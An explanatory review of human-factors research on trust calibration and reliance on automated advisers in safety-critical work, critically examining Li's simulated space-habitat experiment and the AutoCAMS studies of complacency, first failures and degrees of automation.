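# Trust calibration in safety-critical human-AI teams under heavy cognitive load, and how far laboratory findings transfer

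## Trust, reliance, reliability and workload

Trust calibration is the match between how much a person trusts an automated system and what that system can do. Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, have examined it since the 1980s, first with autopilots and plant controllers and now with AI assistants. It matters most in safety-critical work such as flying an aircraft, running a chemical plant or keeping the air breathable in a spacecraft. People doing this work have to decide, usually while busy with something else, whether to follow the system's advice or check it first.

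Suppose the pressure in a cooling loop starts to fall while an operator is on the night shift in a plant's control room. An AI assistant attributes the drop to a leaking valve and recommends the procedure for isolating it. The readings that would confirm a leak are two screens away and take about a minute to check. Meanwhile, a technician is waiting on the radio, a tank needs watching while it fills, and the shift log is behind. The operator can start the procedure at once, check the readings first, or diagnose the fault without the assistant. The wisest choice depends a good deal on how often the assistant is right, but other factors also affect what the operator does.

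### An attitude and an action

The most widely used definition of trust comes from *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review of research on trust between people and trust in machines. It defines trust as the attitude that an agent, either a machine or another person, will help someone achieve their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Both conditions matter. An operator who can see a valve dripping does not need to trust a diagnosis that it is leaking, and one who would lose nothing from a wrong diagnosis has little at stake in trusting it.

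Reliance is what the person does: following the agent, using it, or leaving its work unchecked. Lee and See place trust and reliance at different points in a sequence taken from social psychology, in which beliefs shape an attitude, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention becomes behaviour if circumstances allow. Circumstances often prevent that last step. An operator may trust an automated controller and mean to use it, yet have no time to switch it on, or find that setting it up takes more effort than it saves. Reliance also depends on self-confidence, since someone who trusts the assistant but trusts their own diagnosis more will probably go with their own.

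People can also rely heavily on automation they trust little. Kohn and colleagues (2021), in *Measurement of Trust in Automation*, a survey of thirty ways to measure trust, point out that busy people may fall back on automation because they have no attention to spare. An observer who sees only their behaviour would then wrongly infer that they trust it. This pattern also occurs outside control rooms. In the interviews behind *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026), students trusted their teaching staff more than an AI system but relied on the AI system more.

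Trust and reliance are only weakly linked when measured across many people. Patton and Wickens (2024), in *The relationship of trust and dependence*, reviewed studies of the correlation between trust and reliance (which they call dependence) and found that it was low on average. They also found that in experiments that varied the automation's reliability, trust ratings rose about twice as fast as reliance did. Schrills, Franke and colleagues (2025), in *Questioning trust in AI research*, had 149 people judge patterns in abstract figures with an AI's advice. Trust again correlated only weakly with reliance, which instead matched the reliability level that the experimenters had told people to expect.

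*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports a somewhat higher figure, but for people's ratings of their own reliance. Those ratings correlated at 0.425 with how often people followed the AI's advice, which accounts for about 18% of the variation. The correlation was negative within each of three experimental conditions, so the pooled figure should be read with caution. All of these figures compare different people, so they don't show whether one operator's reliance changes with that operator's own trust from hour to hour.

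Lee and See claim that trust guides reliance but does not fully determine it. People can rely on automation too much or too little. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* failed to step in when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. In some paper mills, operators rejected automated controllers and lost much of the benefit. Lee and See trace both sorts of failure partly to a mismatch between trust and capability, and they use three terms to describe how well the two match. Calibration is the overall match. Resolution is how finely trust separates different levels of capability. An operator whose trust barely changes when an assistant goes from 95% correct to 60% has poor resolution. Specificity is whether the operator trusts the right part of the system at the right time. For example, the operator might trust the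 assistant on valves but less on pumps, and less still on a day when half the sensors are down for maintenance.

People base this trust on what they know about the system's performance and how it works, and on what they believe its purpose is. Beliefs about purpose matter more in social uses of AI.

### How much the system does, and how it fails

Lee and See define automation as technology that actively selects data, transforms information, makes decisions or controls processes. These four functions run roughly from the lowest degree of automation to the highest. Software at the first level moves the falling pressure to the top of the operator's display. At the second, it combines pressure and flow to estimate where the leak is. The assistant in the control room is at the third level because it picks the procedure, and a system at the fourth would close the valve itself. An operator relies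 on a recommendation by accepting it, and on a system that acts by itself by leaving it alone. For systems that act by themselves, researchers therefore count interventions, the occasions on which the person takes back control.

Reliability is the share of cases in which the system's output is correct. *Standard Measures for Use in Analog Studies, ISS, and Research* (Wenzel, 2021), a NASA guide to measuring how space crews perform, cites a calculation that it takes at least 459 observations to be 99% confident that an error rate is below 1%. An operator who has seen forty correct recommendations in a row has far too few observations for that level of confidence.

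A single accuracy percentage also does not show which kind of error a system makes. Suppose an alarm system monitors 100 situations, ten of which are real leaks. If it misses five of the leaks and makes no other mistake, it is 95% accurate. If it catches all ten but also sounds five false alarms, it is still 95% accurate, but one alarm in three is false. A missed leak leaves the operator unaware of a problem, while a false alarm takes the operator away from other work, and after enough of them, people start to ignore alarms.

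Misses and false alarms affect different behaviour. Patton (2023), in *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use*, follows a convention that divides reliance in the broad sense into compliance, which is acting on an alarm, and reliance in a narrower sense, which is taking the absence of an alarm to mean that all is well. Misses reduce reliance in the narrower sense, while false alarms make people respond to alarms more slowly or not at all. Chancey and colleagues (2017), in *Trust and the Compliance–Reliance Paradigm*, built an experiment around this distinction. Their 88 participants performed a simulated flight task with signalling systems that were right 90% or 60% of the time, and that erred towards false alarms for some people and towards misses for others.

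### Measuring workload

The technician on the radio, the filling tank and the unwritten log all add to workload, the mental demand of everything a person is doing at the time. Performance on the main task is a poor measure of workload, because an operator can stay fast and accurate while feeling overloaded. People who are bored because they have too little work also make errors and lose track of their surroundings, much as overloaded people do.

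The most common workload questionnaire is the NASA Task Load Index, or NASA-TLX. People rate a task on six scales: mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, their own performance, effort and frustration. They also rank how well each scale fits their idea of workload, and those rankings weight the ratings in an overall score. The weighting accounts for people meaning different things by "workload", such as time pressure or mental strain. Wenzel raises a second problem that the weighting does not solve: people use rating scales differently, so the middle of the scale is not medium workload for everyone.

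A secondary task measures workload without ratings. The experimenter adds a small extra task, such as pressing a button whenever a light comes on or doing mental arithmetic, and treats worse performance on it as a sign that the main task is using up the person's capacity. In studies of AI assistants, checking the assistant also takes time away from the extra task. One weakness of the method is that the result depends on how much the two tasks overlap, since a light competes with reading gauges more than a tone does. Another is that some people protect the extra task and let the main one slip. Researchers also record heart rate, skin conductance and brain activity, though Wenzel finds no bodily signal that definitively identifies workload.

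### Measuring trust

Researchers usually measure trust with a 12-item questionnaire from *Foundations for an Empirically Determined Scale of Trust in Automated Systems* (Jian, Bisantz and colleagues, 1998). Seven graduate students in linguistics and English helped the team narrow a long list to 96 words related to trust. Another 120 people rated how strongly each word suggested trust or distrust, and 30 more judged the similarity of every pair among the 30 words that remained. The team then based the questionnaire's statements on clusters of similar words. Seven statements are favourable, such as "The system is dependable" and "The system has integrity", and five are unfavourable, such as "I am wary of the system". Respondents rate each from 1 (not at all) to 7 (extremely). Researchers usually reverse the scores for the unfavourable items and average all twelve.

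In *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence*, McGrath and colleagues (2025) had 270 people read short descriptions of AI systems that performed well or badly. Scores on the scale were clearly higher for the systems that performed well, as they should be. The scores also predicted whether people said they would use the system, though people may not act on that intention. Answering twelve questions interrupts a task, so the same team made a three-item version for repeated use.

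It is unclear what the single average means. Jian and colleagues treated trust and distrust as opposite ends of one scale because ratings of how strongly words suggested each correlated at about −0.95. This shows that words that suggest trust do not suggest distrust, but not whether one person can feel some of each towards one machine. In *To Trust or Distrust AI*, Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2025) had 1,485 people watch trustworthy and untrustworthy AI and fill in the questionnaire. Two separate factors, trust and distrust, fitted the answers much better than one. In the HRI Scale Database entry *Trust in Automation* (2025), expert reviewers add that the developers never reported how they turned the words into the questionnaire's statements.

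Such a score cannot be compared directly with the system's reliability to measure calibration. Suppose an operator's average is 5.6 out of 7 and the assistant is right 80% of the time. Dividing 5.6 by 7 gives exactly 80%, which looks like perfect calibration. But the scale starts at 1, so 5.6 is about 77% of the way from bottom to top, and the questionnaire provides no basis for choosing between the two conversions. A more serious problem is that the numbers only put answers in order. Nobody has shown that the step from 3 to 4 equals the step from 5 to 6, or that one person's 5 means the same as another's. Several of the items also concern deception, integrity or familiarity, which have no equivalent to being right 80% of the time.

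Researchers can test whether trust scores rise and fall with reliability. They can also ask participants how many of the next 100 recommendations will be correct. This estimate is in the same unit as reliability, so it can be compared with the true figure, but it measures only a belief about accuracy, which is one part of trust.

### Counting reliance

One behaviour that is easy to count is the verification rate, the share of recommendations for which the person opens the underlying data before acting. Kohn and colleagues treat checking as a sign of distrust, but note that people also weigh the time and effort it takes. Some experimenters set this burden deliberately, for example with a 30-second penalty per check. A low rate may therefore reflect trust or just a heavy workload, and it indicates complacency only when people check less than the task requires.

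The acceptance rate is the share of recommendations that the person follows. It is simple and common, and on its own it cannot show whether the person followed the right ones. For that, researchers need two fractions:

- Overreliance = wrong recommendations accepted ÷ all wrong recommendations
- Underreliance = right recommendations rejected ÷ all right recommendations

Here is an invented case. An assistant makes 100 recommendations, of which 80 are right.

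| | Accepted | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right recommendations | 76 | 4 | 80 |
| Wrong recommendations | 15 | 5 | 20 |
| All | 91 | 9 | 100 |

Underreliance is 4 out of 80, or 5%, and overreliance is 15 out of 20, or 75%. Neither can be worked out from the acceptance rate of 91% alone. A person who accepted all 80 right recommendations and 11 of the 20 wrong ones would have the same acceptance rate, but no underreliance and 55% overreliance. If rejecting a wrong recommendation always leads to the correct action, and rejecting a right one never does, the person in the table is correct 81 times, one more than the 80 they would get by accepting every recommendation.

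Lowering the acceptance rate to match the reliability doesn't help either. If 80 of 100 recommendations are right, someone who accepts 80% at random will on average accept 64 right ones and 16 wrong ones. Counting the 4 wrong ones they reject, they will be correct 68 times, compared with 80 for blind following. This is why Lee and See's resolution and specificity matter. The gain comes from telling good advice from bad case by case, which an average level of trust can't do, however well it matches the average reliability.

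Researchers disagree about which cases to count in these fractions. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, ten used overreliance and underreliance much as above. Another ten used a stricter approach, which *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) also follows, and counted overreliance only when a person was right at first, saw wrong advice and switched. Suppose the person in the table was right at first in ten of the 20 cases with wrong advice, and made the same mistake as the assistant in the other ten. The person then kept five of the ten correct answers and changed five, so overreliance is 50% by the strict measure, compared with 75% by the simpler one.

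The strict version isolates the harm the advice did, but it requires people to commit to an answer before they see the advice, as they did in 20 of the 22 experiments. An operator who is talking to a technician by radio and already has a recommendation on the screen rarely commits to an answer first.

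## A space-habitat experiment with a reliable and an unreliable assistant

Crews on long space missions will have to work more closely with onboard software, because answers from mission control take longer to arrive the farther they travel from Earth. It would help to know how far they trust that software. *Measure and Manage Trust in Human-AI Conversations* (Li, 2023), a doctoral dissertation at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, describes an experiment on this problem that Mengyao Li ran with Erickson, Cross and John Lee, a co-author of *Trust in automation*. The experiment combines a recommendation that people can accept or reject, a deadline, a secondary task and repeated trust ratings.

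Twenty-four people took part, 18 women and six men from the Madison area, with an average age of about 24. Li wanted volunteers with some technical background, such as courses in science or engineering. They worked online because of COVID-19, in two sessions of up to two hours on separate days, and earned $30 an hour.

The participants managed the carbon dioxide removal system of a simulated space habitat. Without such a system, the carbon dioxide that people breathe out would build up in the sealed cabin and poison them. The participants chose procedures for running the system, and a program called PRIDE carried out the steps. They could rely on their training and on Bucky, a scripted voice assistant that recommended a procedure each time.

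Bucky came in two versions. One always gave the right recommendation, and the other was right 20% of the time. Each participant worked through two cycles with each version, and each cycle had three events (starting the system up, venting it and shutting it down), which makes 12 events per person. The 20% must be approximate, since 20% of the six events with that version is 1.2. Participants had 25 minutes to finish each cycle before the imaginary crew would suffer carbon dioxide poisoning.

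Li chose such a wide contrast because the team also wanted recordings of people speaking with high and low trust, which it would use to train software that estimates trust from speech.

### One event, step by step

In a venting event with the unreliable version, Bucky recommends a procedure, and the participant either accepts it or picks a different one. If the participant accepts a wrong recommendation, PRIDE begins to run the procedure while the participant does the secondary task, reporting the state of the removal system to Bucky. Then an error occurs, and the participant has to stop the procedure by hand and choose again.

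The participant then decides whether the procedure needs to be run again. Bucky again advises, this time on whether the system is in the wrong state and whether a different procedure is needed, and the participant can accept or reject the advice as before.

After the event, Bucky asks six questions about how it went. Some are about the participant's strategy and feelings, and others are about Bucky, such as "How can I be more helpful in terms of providing recommendations?" The participant then finishes by filling in the 12-item trust questionnaire by Jian and colleagues. A cycle took about 40 minutes, including the conversations and questionnaires.

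All the trust ratings were therefore given after the event, when the participant knew how it had turned out, so they don't record how much someone trusted Bucky while deciding. In *Towards a Conversational Measure of Trust* (Li, Alsaid and colleagues, 2020), a plan for this line of work that NASA's Human Research Program funded, the team had already warned that asking about trust in conversation does not suit high workload or short time windows. They also left open whether the assistant or a separate voice should ask the questions. In the experiment Bucky asked about itself, and some people may have given kinder answers than they would have given a third party.

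Each event also produced two decisions to accept or reject advice, which could have been compared with the known right answers to measure overreliance and underreliance. But Li's chapters on the experiment report no acceptance rates, error rates or scores on the secondary task. This is a serious gap because trust and reliance are only weakly linked. Someone who gave the unreliable Bucky a high rating may have followed its bad advice, or may have liked the assistant but ignored it.

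### How far trust fell

Average trust was 5.78 out of 7 for the reliable version and 4.37 for the unreliable one. Li gives the difference as 1.38 points, although subtracting the averages gives 1.41. The averages were 1.2 standard deviations apart (Cohen's d = 1.20), which is conventionally considered a large effect.

The calculation behind it treats each rating as if it came from a different person, but 24 people gave several each. A second test in the dissertation compares each person's average for one version with the same person's average for the other, which lowers the test statistic from 8.42 to 4.12. The difference is still far too large to put down to chance, but it is less certain than the first test suggests. Dividing 4.12 by the square root of 24 gives another effect size, 0.84, which measures the average change in trust relative to how much that change varied from person to person.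 This variation was considerable.

So people's trust did respond to reliability, but scores on this questionnaire can't show whether it responded enough. Strikingly, an assistant that was wrong about four times in five still scored above 4, the middle of the scale. One possible reason is that some items concern deception. Bucky gave bad advice, but nothing in the experiment suggested that it meant to deceive anyone.

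### Why some people kept trusting the poor assistant

Trust ratings varied more for the unreliable version (standard deviation 1.44) than for the reliable one (0.86). Li plotted each person's ratings across the experiment and found that some people's trust stayed steady while other people's dropped sharply. The plot highlights the three people whose trust varied most and the three whose trust varied least, which may make the split look cleaner than it was. Li does not say how many people showed each pattern.

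People's trust in the assistant might diverge because they were different to begin with, or because small early differences grew as they used it. Li compares this to an old puzzle about accidents, in which someone who has had one accident is more likely to have another, either because that person was always accident-prone or because the first accident changed something. If trust in automation is mostly a lasting trait, it will help employers to select operators carefully, but if it develops in use, they would need to change how the assistant behaves.

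Li favours the second explanation and calls it a bifurcation, a mathematical term for a point at which a small change in a system's conditions suddenly changes the kind of behaviour it shows. On this account, two operators might start with almost equal trust. After the first bad recommendation, one decides to work alone and from then on notices mainly the assistant's failings, while the other keeps using it and notices mainly its successes. Each new experience confirms the choice already made, so their levels of trust diverge.

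To test this, Li fitted four regression models to the trust ratings. All four give each person an average level of their own.

| Model | What it adds to each person's own average | R² | Typical error, in scale points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Nothing | 0.40 | 0.97 |
| Individual differences | Scores for complacency and for propensity to trust | 0.41 | 1.03 |
| Reliability and exposure | Which version of Bucky, and whether it was the first or second cycle with it | 0.68 | 0.70 |
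| Trust dynamics | The same, plus a change in the effect of reliability between cycles and a separate reaction to reliability for each person | 0.84 | 0.48 |

R² is the share of the variation in the ratings that a model accounts for. The baseline R² of 0.40 means that differences between raters account for 40% of the variation. Adding reliability and exposure raises this to 68%, and almost all of the gain comes from reliability, because exposure had no clear effect in that model.

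The trust dynamics model fits even better. Extra terms nearly always improve a model's fit, so Li also used the Akaike information criterion, which penalises them. Lower scores are better, and the score fell from 555 to 481. The estimated gap in trust between the two versions also widened with experience. In the first cycle, trust in the unreliable version was 1.10 points lower than trust in the reliable one. By the second cycle, trust in the unreliable version had fallen by about half a point and trust in the reliable version had risen by a quarter of a point, so the gap was about 1.9 points.

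This is good evidence that people reacted differently to the same bad advice, but much weaker evidence for a bifurcation. The model estimates the size of each person's reaction separately, so it describes how people diverged without explaining why. Testing Li's account would require a model in which each rating depends on the previous one and on whether the person had just followed Bucky. None of the four models includes either factor.

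The task also fits the account poorly. Anyone who kept accepting the unreliable Bucky's recommendations would have run into repeated errors and had to stop each wrong procedure by hand, which should have lowered their trust. Perhaps the people whose ratings stayed high were rejecting the advice and didn't much mind that it was bad, or perhaps they were thinking of the reliable version. Acceptance rates would help to decide between these possibilities.

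#### The two personality questionnaires

Li's case against lasting traits is based on two questionnaires. One measures propensity to trust machines with six statements, such as "I usually trust machines until there is a reason not to." The other measures complacency with ten statements, such as "Constantly monitoring an automation is a waste of time." Adding both sets of scores to the model raised R² by only 0.01, and neither had a statistically significant effect.

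However, the tiny rise in R² shows very little, because the baseline already includes a separate average for each person, which absorbs any stable difference between people. Even a questionnaire that predicted those averages perfectly could hardly have raised R².

The two models don't seem to use the same data either. Li reports two fit scores for each model, and the difference between them depends only on the number of terms in the model and the number of ratings. Working backwards from that difference gives 215 ratings, of a possible 288, for the baseline and the two later models, and 189 for the individual differences model. A few people probably didn't finish the personality questionnaires, which would explain why the typical error rose from 0.97 to 1.03 when Li added information.

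A better check compares the questionnaire scores directly with the model's estimates for each person. Li did this and found almost no relation, with R² below 0.01 for complacency and 0.03 for propensity to trust. But with 24 people, R² has to reach about 0.16 to be statistically significant, so the study could easily have missed a modest link. The trust dynamics model also makes two estimates per person, one of their overall level of trust and one of their reaction to the unreliable version. Li gives only one figure per questionnaire, though the reaction estimate is the one that would show who keeps trusting a poor assistant.

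Other experiments have linked personal traits to how trust changes. *Clustering Trust Dynamics in a Human-Robot Sequential Decision-Making Task* (2022) sorted 45 people into three groups by how their trust changed over time. "Bayesian decision makers" adjusted their trust in line with what they saw, "oscillators" had trust that swung up and down, and "disbelievers" had low trust throughout. Propensity to trust differed only marginally between the groups, which is consistent with Li's result. Expectations of automation, which Li did not measure, differed clearly and were lowest among disbelievers. *Predicting Trust Dynamics Type Using Seven Personal Characteristics* (2024) found the same three patterns among 130 people, and the groups differed on seven characteristics, including extraversion and positive mood. The habitat experiment therefore gives grounds to doubt two questionnaires but does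 not rule out personality as a cause.

Lee has since studied how trust diverges in groups. In *Modeling Automation Trust Diffusion in Teams*, Renata and Lee simulated team members who take turns using automation and talk to each other about it. The members' trust did not converge over time, which matched data from human teams. The simulation shows that conversation and experience can produce lasting disagreement about the same machine, but it can't show that this happened to Li's volunteers, who worked alone. Renata and Lee also point out that trust studies usually last hours or days, while a deep-space crew's trust would have months to diverge.

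### What people told the assistant

The answers to Bucky's questions show more fully how people experienced the two versions. In *Modeling Trust Dimensions and Dynamics in Human-Agent Conversation*, Li, Kamaraj and Lee (2024) analysed them with epistemic network analysis, which examines which topics people mention together.

The researchers defined six topics. Four concerned reasoning: Bucky's capability, Bucky's errors, the participant's own capability, and scrutiny of how the system worked. The other two covered emotions: calm, pleasant feelings and tense, unpleasant ones such as frustration or confusion. Two people and an automatic classifier then marked which topics appeared in each of 1,981 lines of conversation. Software counted how often two topics came up within 12 lines of each other. It turned each participant's counts into a network and placed the networks on a two-dimensional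 map, where participants who linked the same topics lay close together.

With the reliable version, participants' strongest association was between Bucky's capability and calm feelings. One told it, "I think your performance was good since it worked out well." Participants also tended to mention their own ability alongside Bucky's. With the unreliable version, they associated errors with frustration and confusion, and talked about the system in detail when discussing errors. One explained that only one of the available procedures could work, because it alone powered up a subsystem before activating another that depended on it.

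On the map's horizontal axis, which ran from Bucky's capability to its errors, the two versions were very far apart, with an effect size of 4.72. Effects that large are rare in psychology, but this one is not very surprising, because Bucky asked people directly about its performance and they had little reason to complain of errors when it made none. The result shows that people noticed the bad advice and talked about it, but it is weaker evidence of how much the advice affected their trust in Bucky.

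The vertical axis ran between the emotional topics, and both versions averaged exactly 0.00 on it. Li and colleagues took this to mean that reliability affected people's reasoning about Bucky more than their feelings, but that conclusion is doubtful. Two averages of exactly 0.00 would be a remarkable coincidence in real conversations. They would be expected if the software drew the horizontal axis through the two averages, a common option in this kind of analysis that leaves no difference on the vertical axis. The strongest links are also evidence against the conclusion, since people sounded calm about one version and frustrated with the other.

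The team also seems too quick to suggest a self-serving bias, in which people credit themselves when things go well and blame the system when they go badly. The unreliable Bucky was to blame for most of its bad recommendations, so people who said so were being accurate.

The researchers also tracked how the conversations changed from one event to the next. People using the reliable version came to talk mostly about what Bucky could do. Those using the unreliable version first talked about its errors, then moved towards working out how it should behave, and their topics varied more. This looks like a shift towards verification, but people were answering questions about their strategy after making their choices, so it is unclear how much they checked before choosing.

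### How much the design can support

Li tested only 100% and 20% reliability, so the experiment provides no data on the range between them. Few organisations would keep an assistant that was wrong four times in five. A more realistic test would be whether operators notice a fall from 95% to 85%, since their trust could closely follow the large difference but miss the small one. The extremes also make the decisions unusually easy, because a participant who worked out which version was running could accept everything from one and distrust nearly everything from the other. With an assistant that is right 85% of the time, operators have the harder task of finding the bad recommendations among the good ones.

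Much also depends on which version people met first, which Li does not report. One participant was confused because it was "the first time Bucky's been incorrect" after being so accurate, which suggests that this person had started with the reliable version. Both versions had the same name, so people may have felt that a single assistant had changed.

Other evidence suggests that the order in which participants met the two versions would matter. *Clustering Human Trust Dynamics for Customized Real-time Prediction* (2021) tracked trust during a drive in which the automation performed poorly at two intersections. Trust rose gradually while the automation worked well, fell steeply at the first failure, and partly recovered before the second. Someone who had spent two cycles with a flawless Bucky would have had more trust to lose, and might also have expected Bucky to recover. If everyone met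 the versions in the same order, practice and tiredness could also account for part of the difference between them.

Li describes the task as safety-critical and cognitively heavy, which may be fair, but the experiment did not test the effect of workload. Every participant had the same deadline and secondary task with both versions of the assistant, and no one worked without these demands. Workload may also have differed unintentionally between the versions, because participants who accepted a wrong procedure had to stop and replace it while continuing the secondary task. Some of the drop in trust may therefore reflect annoyance at the extra work.

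Lee and See's definition of trust requires that a person be vulnerable, but these participants worked at their own computers and faced no real danger. Li acknowledges this and suggests that it weakened the emotional side of trust, since a failure of the removal system could not affect anyone's surroundings. The participants were also students or young adults with a few hours' experience of the system. An astronaut would know the equipment far better and would be in danger if it failed.

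Li's warnings about generalisation mostly concern the conversations. Bucky followed a decision tree and couldn't hold a free conversation, which limited how much people said and what they talked about. Much of their vocabulary was specific to carbon dioxide removal, so researchers studying another task would have to redefine the topics. Li also cautions that the words people use about an assistant's performance may not apply to other kinds of trust, such as trust between people. Before applying the findings elsewhere, researchers should ask whether the task and the relationship between person and assistant are similar enough. Li recommends further studies of social and non-critical conversations, and began to address this with a later game about sharing resources with an AI teammate.

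## How an agent's reliability changes what people check

Li's experiment showed that people trusted a bad assistant less, but it did not show whether they checked its advice. Experiments with another simulated spacecraft provide much of this missing evidence, because the computer logs every reading a person opens before acting.

### An alarm and a diagnosis

The European Space Agency funded the first version of this simulation, the Cabin Air Management System (CAMS). *Effects of training on short- and long-term skill retention* (Sauer, Hockey and Wastell, 2000) describes it as a model of a life-support system with five linked parts, which control oxygen, carbon dioxide, pressure, temperature and humidity. Automatic controllers normally keep each within a target range, such as 19.0% to 20.5% for oxygen, and the operator steps in when something breaks. The simulated cabin changes much faster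 than a real one so that several faults fit into a session.

AutoCAMS adds an automated aid that diagnoses the faults. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) reports two experiments with version 2.0. In this version, nine faults, such as a leaking valve or a sensor that gives false readings, can affect the oxygen or nitrogen supply.

When a fault occurs, a red alarm comes on and a clock starts counting the seconds. The aid, AFIRA, names a cause. The operator can accept the diagnosis at once or check it first, which takes some effort because the readings are hidden. Clicking on a tank, flow meter or history graph reveals it for ten seconds. The repair then takes a minute, during which the affected gas has to be kept within range. The alarm turns green if the diagnosis was right. Otherwise it stays red, and the operator has to control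 the system manually until the correct repair is complete. Meanwhile, the operator also has to record the carbon dioxide level every minute and click on an icon that appears about twice a minute.

### Measuring complacency

Even a careful operator can miss a failure, so a miss alone does not show complacency. To call someone complacent, researchers need a standard for how much checking the task requires. Manzey and colleagues therefore worked out which checks would confirm each diagnosis beyond doubt. The simplest faults required two readings, and faults of medium difficulty required three or four. The hardest required two readings and two control actions, because two possible faults looked alike until the operator intervened and watched how the system responded.

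The measure is a fraction:

- Verification score = necessary checks made ÷ checks needed to confirm the diagnosis

Complacency is 100% minus this score. Suppose a diagnosis needs four readings, and an operator opens three of them plus two others that are useful but not decisive. The score is 75%, and the two extra readings don't raise it, because the unopened reading could be the one that contradicts the aid. This is a stricter test than the verification rate, which would count this diagnosis as checked.

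The average can be high even when some checks are incomplete. If the same operator had fully checked three other diagnoses, the average would be almost 94%, but the operator would still have let one diagnosis in four through without fully checking it. The score is also based on clicks, and a person can open a reading without taking it in.

### Checking while the aid is right

The first experiment involved 56 engineering students, who trained in one four-and-a-half-hour session and took the test in another. Fourteen worked without the aid throughout. The others formed three groups of 14, each with a different version of AFIRA. The first version gave only a diagnosis, the second also listed what to do, and the third carried out those actions once the person confirmed the diagnosis.

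Participants completed five 40-minute blocks with six faults in each. The aid was available in the middle three blocks. It diagnosed 18 faults correctly, then misdiagnosed an extra one at the end of the fourth block. The researchers had told participants that the aid was highly reliable but not perfect, and that they should check its diagnoses before ordering a repair.

As correct diagnoses accumulated, people opened fewer of the readings that were helpful but not essential, while their average score for the necessary checks held steady at 93.5%. Manzey and colleagues reasonably interpret this as people learning to check efficiently.

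People skipped more of the necessary checks when the checks took more work. The average score was 97.6% for the simplest faults, 93.1% for those of medium difficulty and 91.1% for the hardest. On the hardest faults, the group with the most automated version of the aid did worst. Most of them opened the necessary readings but tended to skip the control actions needed to tell the two possible faults apart. They may have lost the habit of intervening themselves, because their aid always carried out the control actions after a diagnosis.

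### The first wrong diagnosis

When AFIRA gave its first wrong diagnosis, 18 of the 42 people using it (43%) accepted it. The fault was not especially hard to diagnose, since only one of the 14 people working without the aid got it wrong. Researchers call this the first-failure effect, meaning that people respond worst to the first failure of automation they have only seen succeed. The size of the effect varies widely, and in two similar earlier experiments that Manzey and colleagues review, 21% and 75% of participants accepted a wrong diagnosis.

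The second experiment tested whether an earlier failure makes people more careful. Another 88 engineering students used the most automated version, and each received a wrong diagnosis at the end of the session. It came after five correct diagnoses for half of them and after 20 for the other half. Half of each group had also seen the aid fail on the first fault. The table shows how many accepted the final wrong diagnosis.

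| | After 5 correct diagnoses | After 20 correct diagnoses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No earlier failure | 6 of 22 | 3 of 22 | 9 of 44 (20%) |
| One earlier failure | 0 of 22 | 2 of 22 | 2 of 44 (5%) |

One early failure seems to have made people much less likely to accept the later one. But the comparison involves only 11 errors, and an exact test gives a p-value of 0.049, just under the usual threshold of 0.05.

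The checking data support the same conclusion. Among people who worked through 20 correct diagnoses, those who had seen an early failure made 97.4% of the necessary checks, compared with 92.0% for those who had not. The difference lasted the whole session. Failures during training may have a similar benefit.

Trust, by contrast, fell sharply after the early failure and took about 20 correct diagnoses to return to its starting level, though it never caught up with trust in the other group. Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey (2010), in *Misuse of automation*, a shorter report of the same experiment, conclude that the failure had a more lasting effect on behaviour than on trust. Someone who looked only at the late trust ratings would have thought the failure's effect had largely worn off, but people were still checking almost everything.

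Beliefs about reliability can take longer to recover. In *Human behavioral response to fluctuating automation reliability* (2022), people who had experienced low reliability kept thinking the automation was less reliable. This may be because they went through a period of poor performance rather than the single mistake the students in Berlin saw. In both experiments, though, people's opinions of the automation diverged from how they used it.

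#### Does success make people careless?

Manzey and colleagues expected two feedback loops. In one, correct advice raises trust, people check less, nothing goes wrong, and they learn that they can check even less. In the other, a failure lowers trust and makes people check more. The researchers conclude that both loops affected how much people checked, but their data support only the second.

Trust rose with each block of correct diagnoses, but participants' necessary checks did not decline significantly in either experiment. People who had seen 20 correct diagnoses also made fewer errors than those who had seen only five, although the difference could easily be due to chance. People who had never seen the aid fail seem to have checked slightly too little from the beginning. They had practised with a version that was always right, and a warning that it might fail did not fully make up for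 that. Carelessness may still build up over a longer time, since the researchers say such effects normally develop over months or years, and their participants had only a few hours.

#### Aids that fail often

Both experiments used an aid that was nearly always right. In *System reliability, performance and trust in adaptable automation*, Chavaillaz, Wastell and Sauer (2015) gave 39 people working in AutoCAMS an aid that was right 60%, 80% or 100% of the time, after training in which it never failed. Participants could choose among five degrees of automation during the task.

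People trusted the less reliable aids less but relied on them just as much. With these aids, they diagnosed faults more slowly and were worse at remembering a routine secondary task. They may have left the aids on and checked everything they produced rather than blindly following bad advice, which would be sensible with an aid that is right 60% of the time. More checking could explain the slower diagnoses, but so could time lost to recovering from the aids' mistakes.

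### When the aid does more of the work

In the first Berlin experiment, people did best with the most automated version of AFIRA as long as it was right. They sent the correct repair order after an average of 20.9 seconds, compared with about 28 seconds with the other two versions, and oxygen was out of range for an average of 103 seconds, compared with about 140. All three versions gave the same diagnosis, so people must have accepted it sooner when the aid would also do the rest of the work.

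Human factors researchers have long asked whether such gains lead to worse performance when the automation fails. In *The higher the tree, the harder it falls*, a talk for NASA, Wickens (2021) defends what he calls the lumberjack analogy, in which automation is like a tree that helps while it stands but does more damage when it falls the taller it is.

The first Berlin experiment gives this idea mixed support. The wrong diagnosis misled six of the 14 people who received only a diagnosis, seven of those who also received a list of actions, and five of those whose aid did everything. Manzey and colleagues conclude that the degree of automation did not affect this error, but the groups were too small to show that. If five people in one group made the error, about 12 of the 14 in another would have to make it for the difference to be statistically significant.

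They found a clearer drawback when they removed the aid for the last block. People who had used the two simpler versions kept oxygen in range better than they had in the first block, while those whose aid had done this for them did slightly worse than they had at first. The latter group's ability to diagnose faults did not suffer, presumably because they had kept practising it each time they checked the aid.

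Other experiments agree better with the lumberjack analogy. Manzey and colleagues describe a 2001 study in which Sarter and Schroeder gave pilots an aid for dealing with ice forming on the aircraft. The aid either identified the type of icing or also recommended a response. Wrong information hurt performance in both cases, but more when it came with a recommendation. In *Effects of Levels of Automation on Air Traffic Controller Situation Awareness*, after the automation failed, people were slower to notice an approaching collision if it had been doing more than gathering information. The delay was linked to poorer situation awareness, in this case knowledge of the aircraft's altitudes and destinations.

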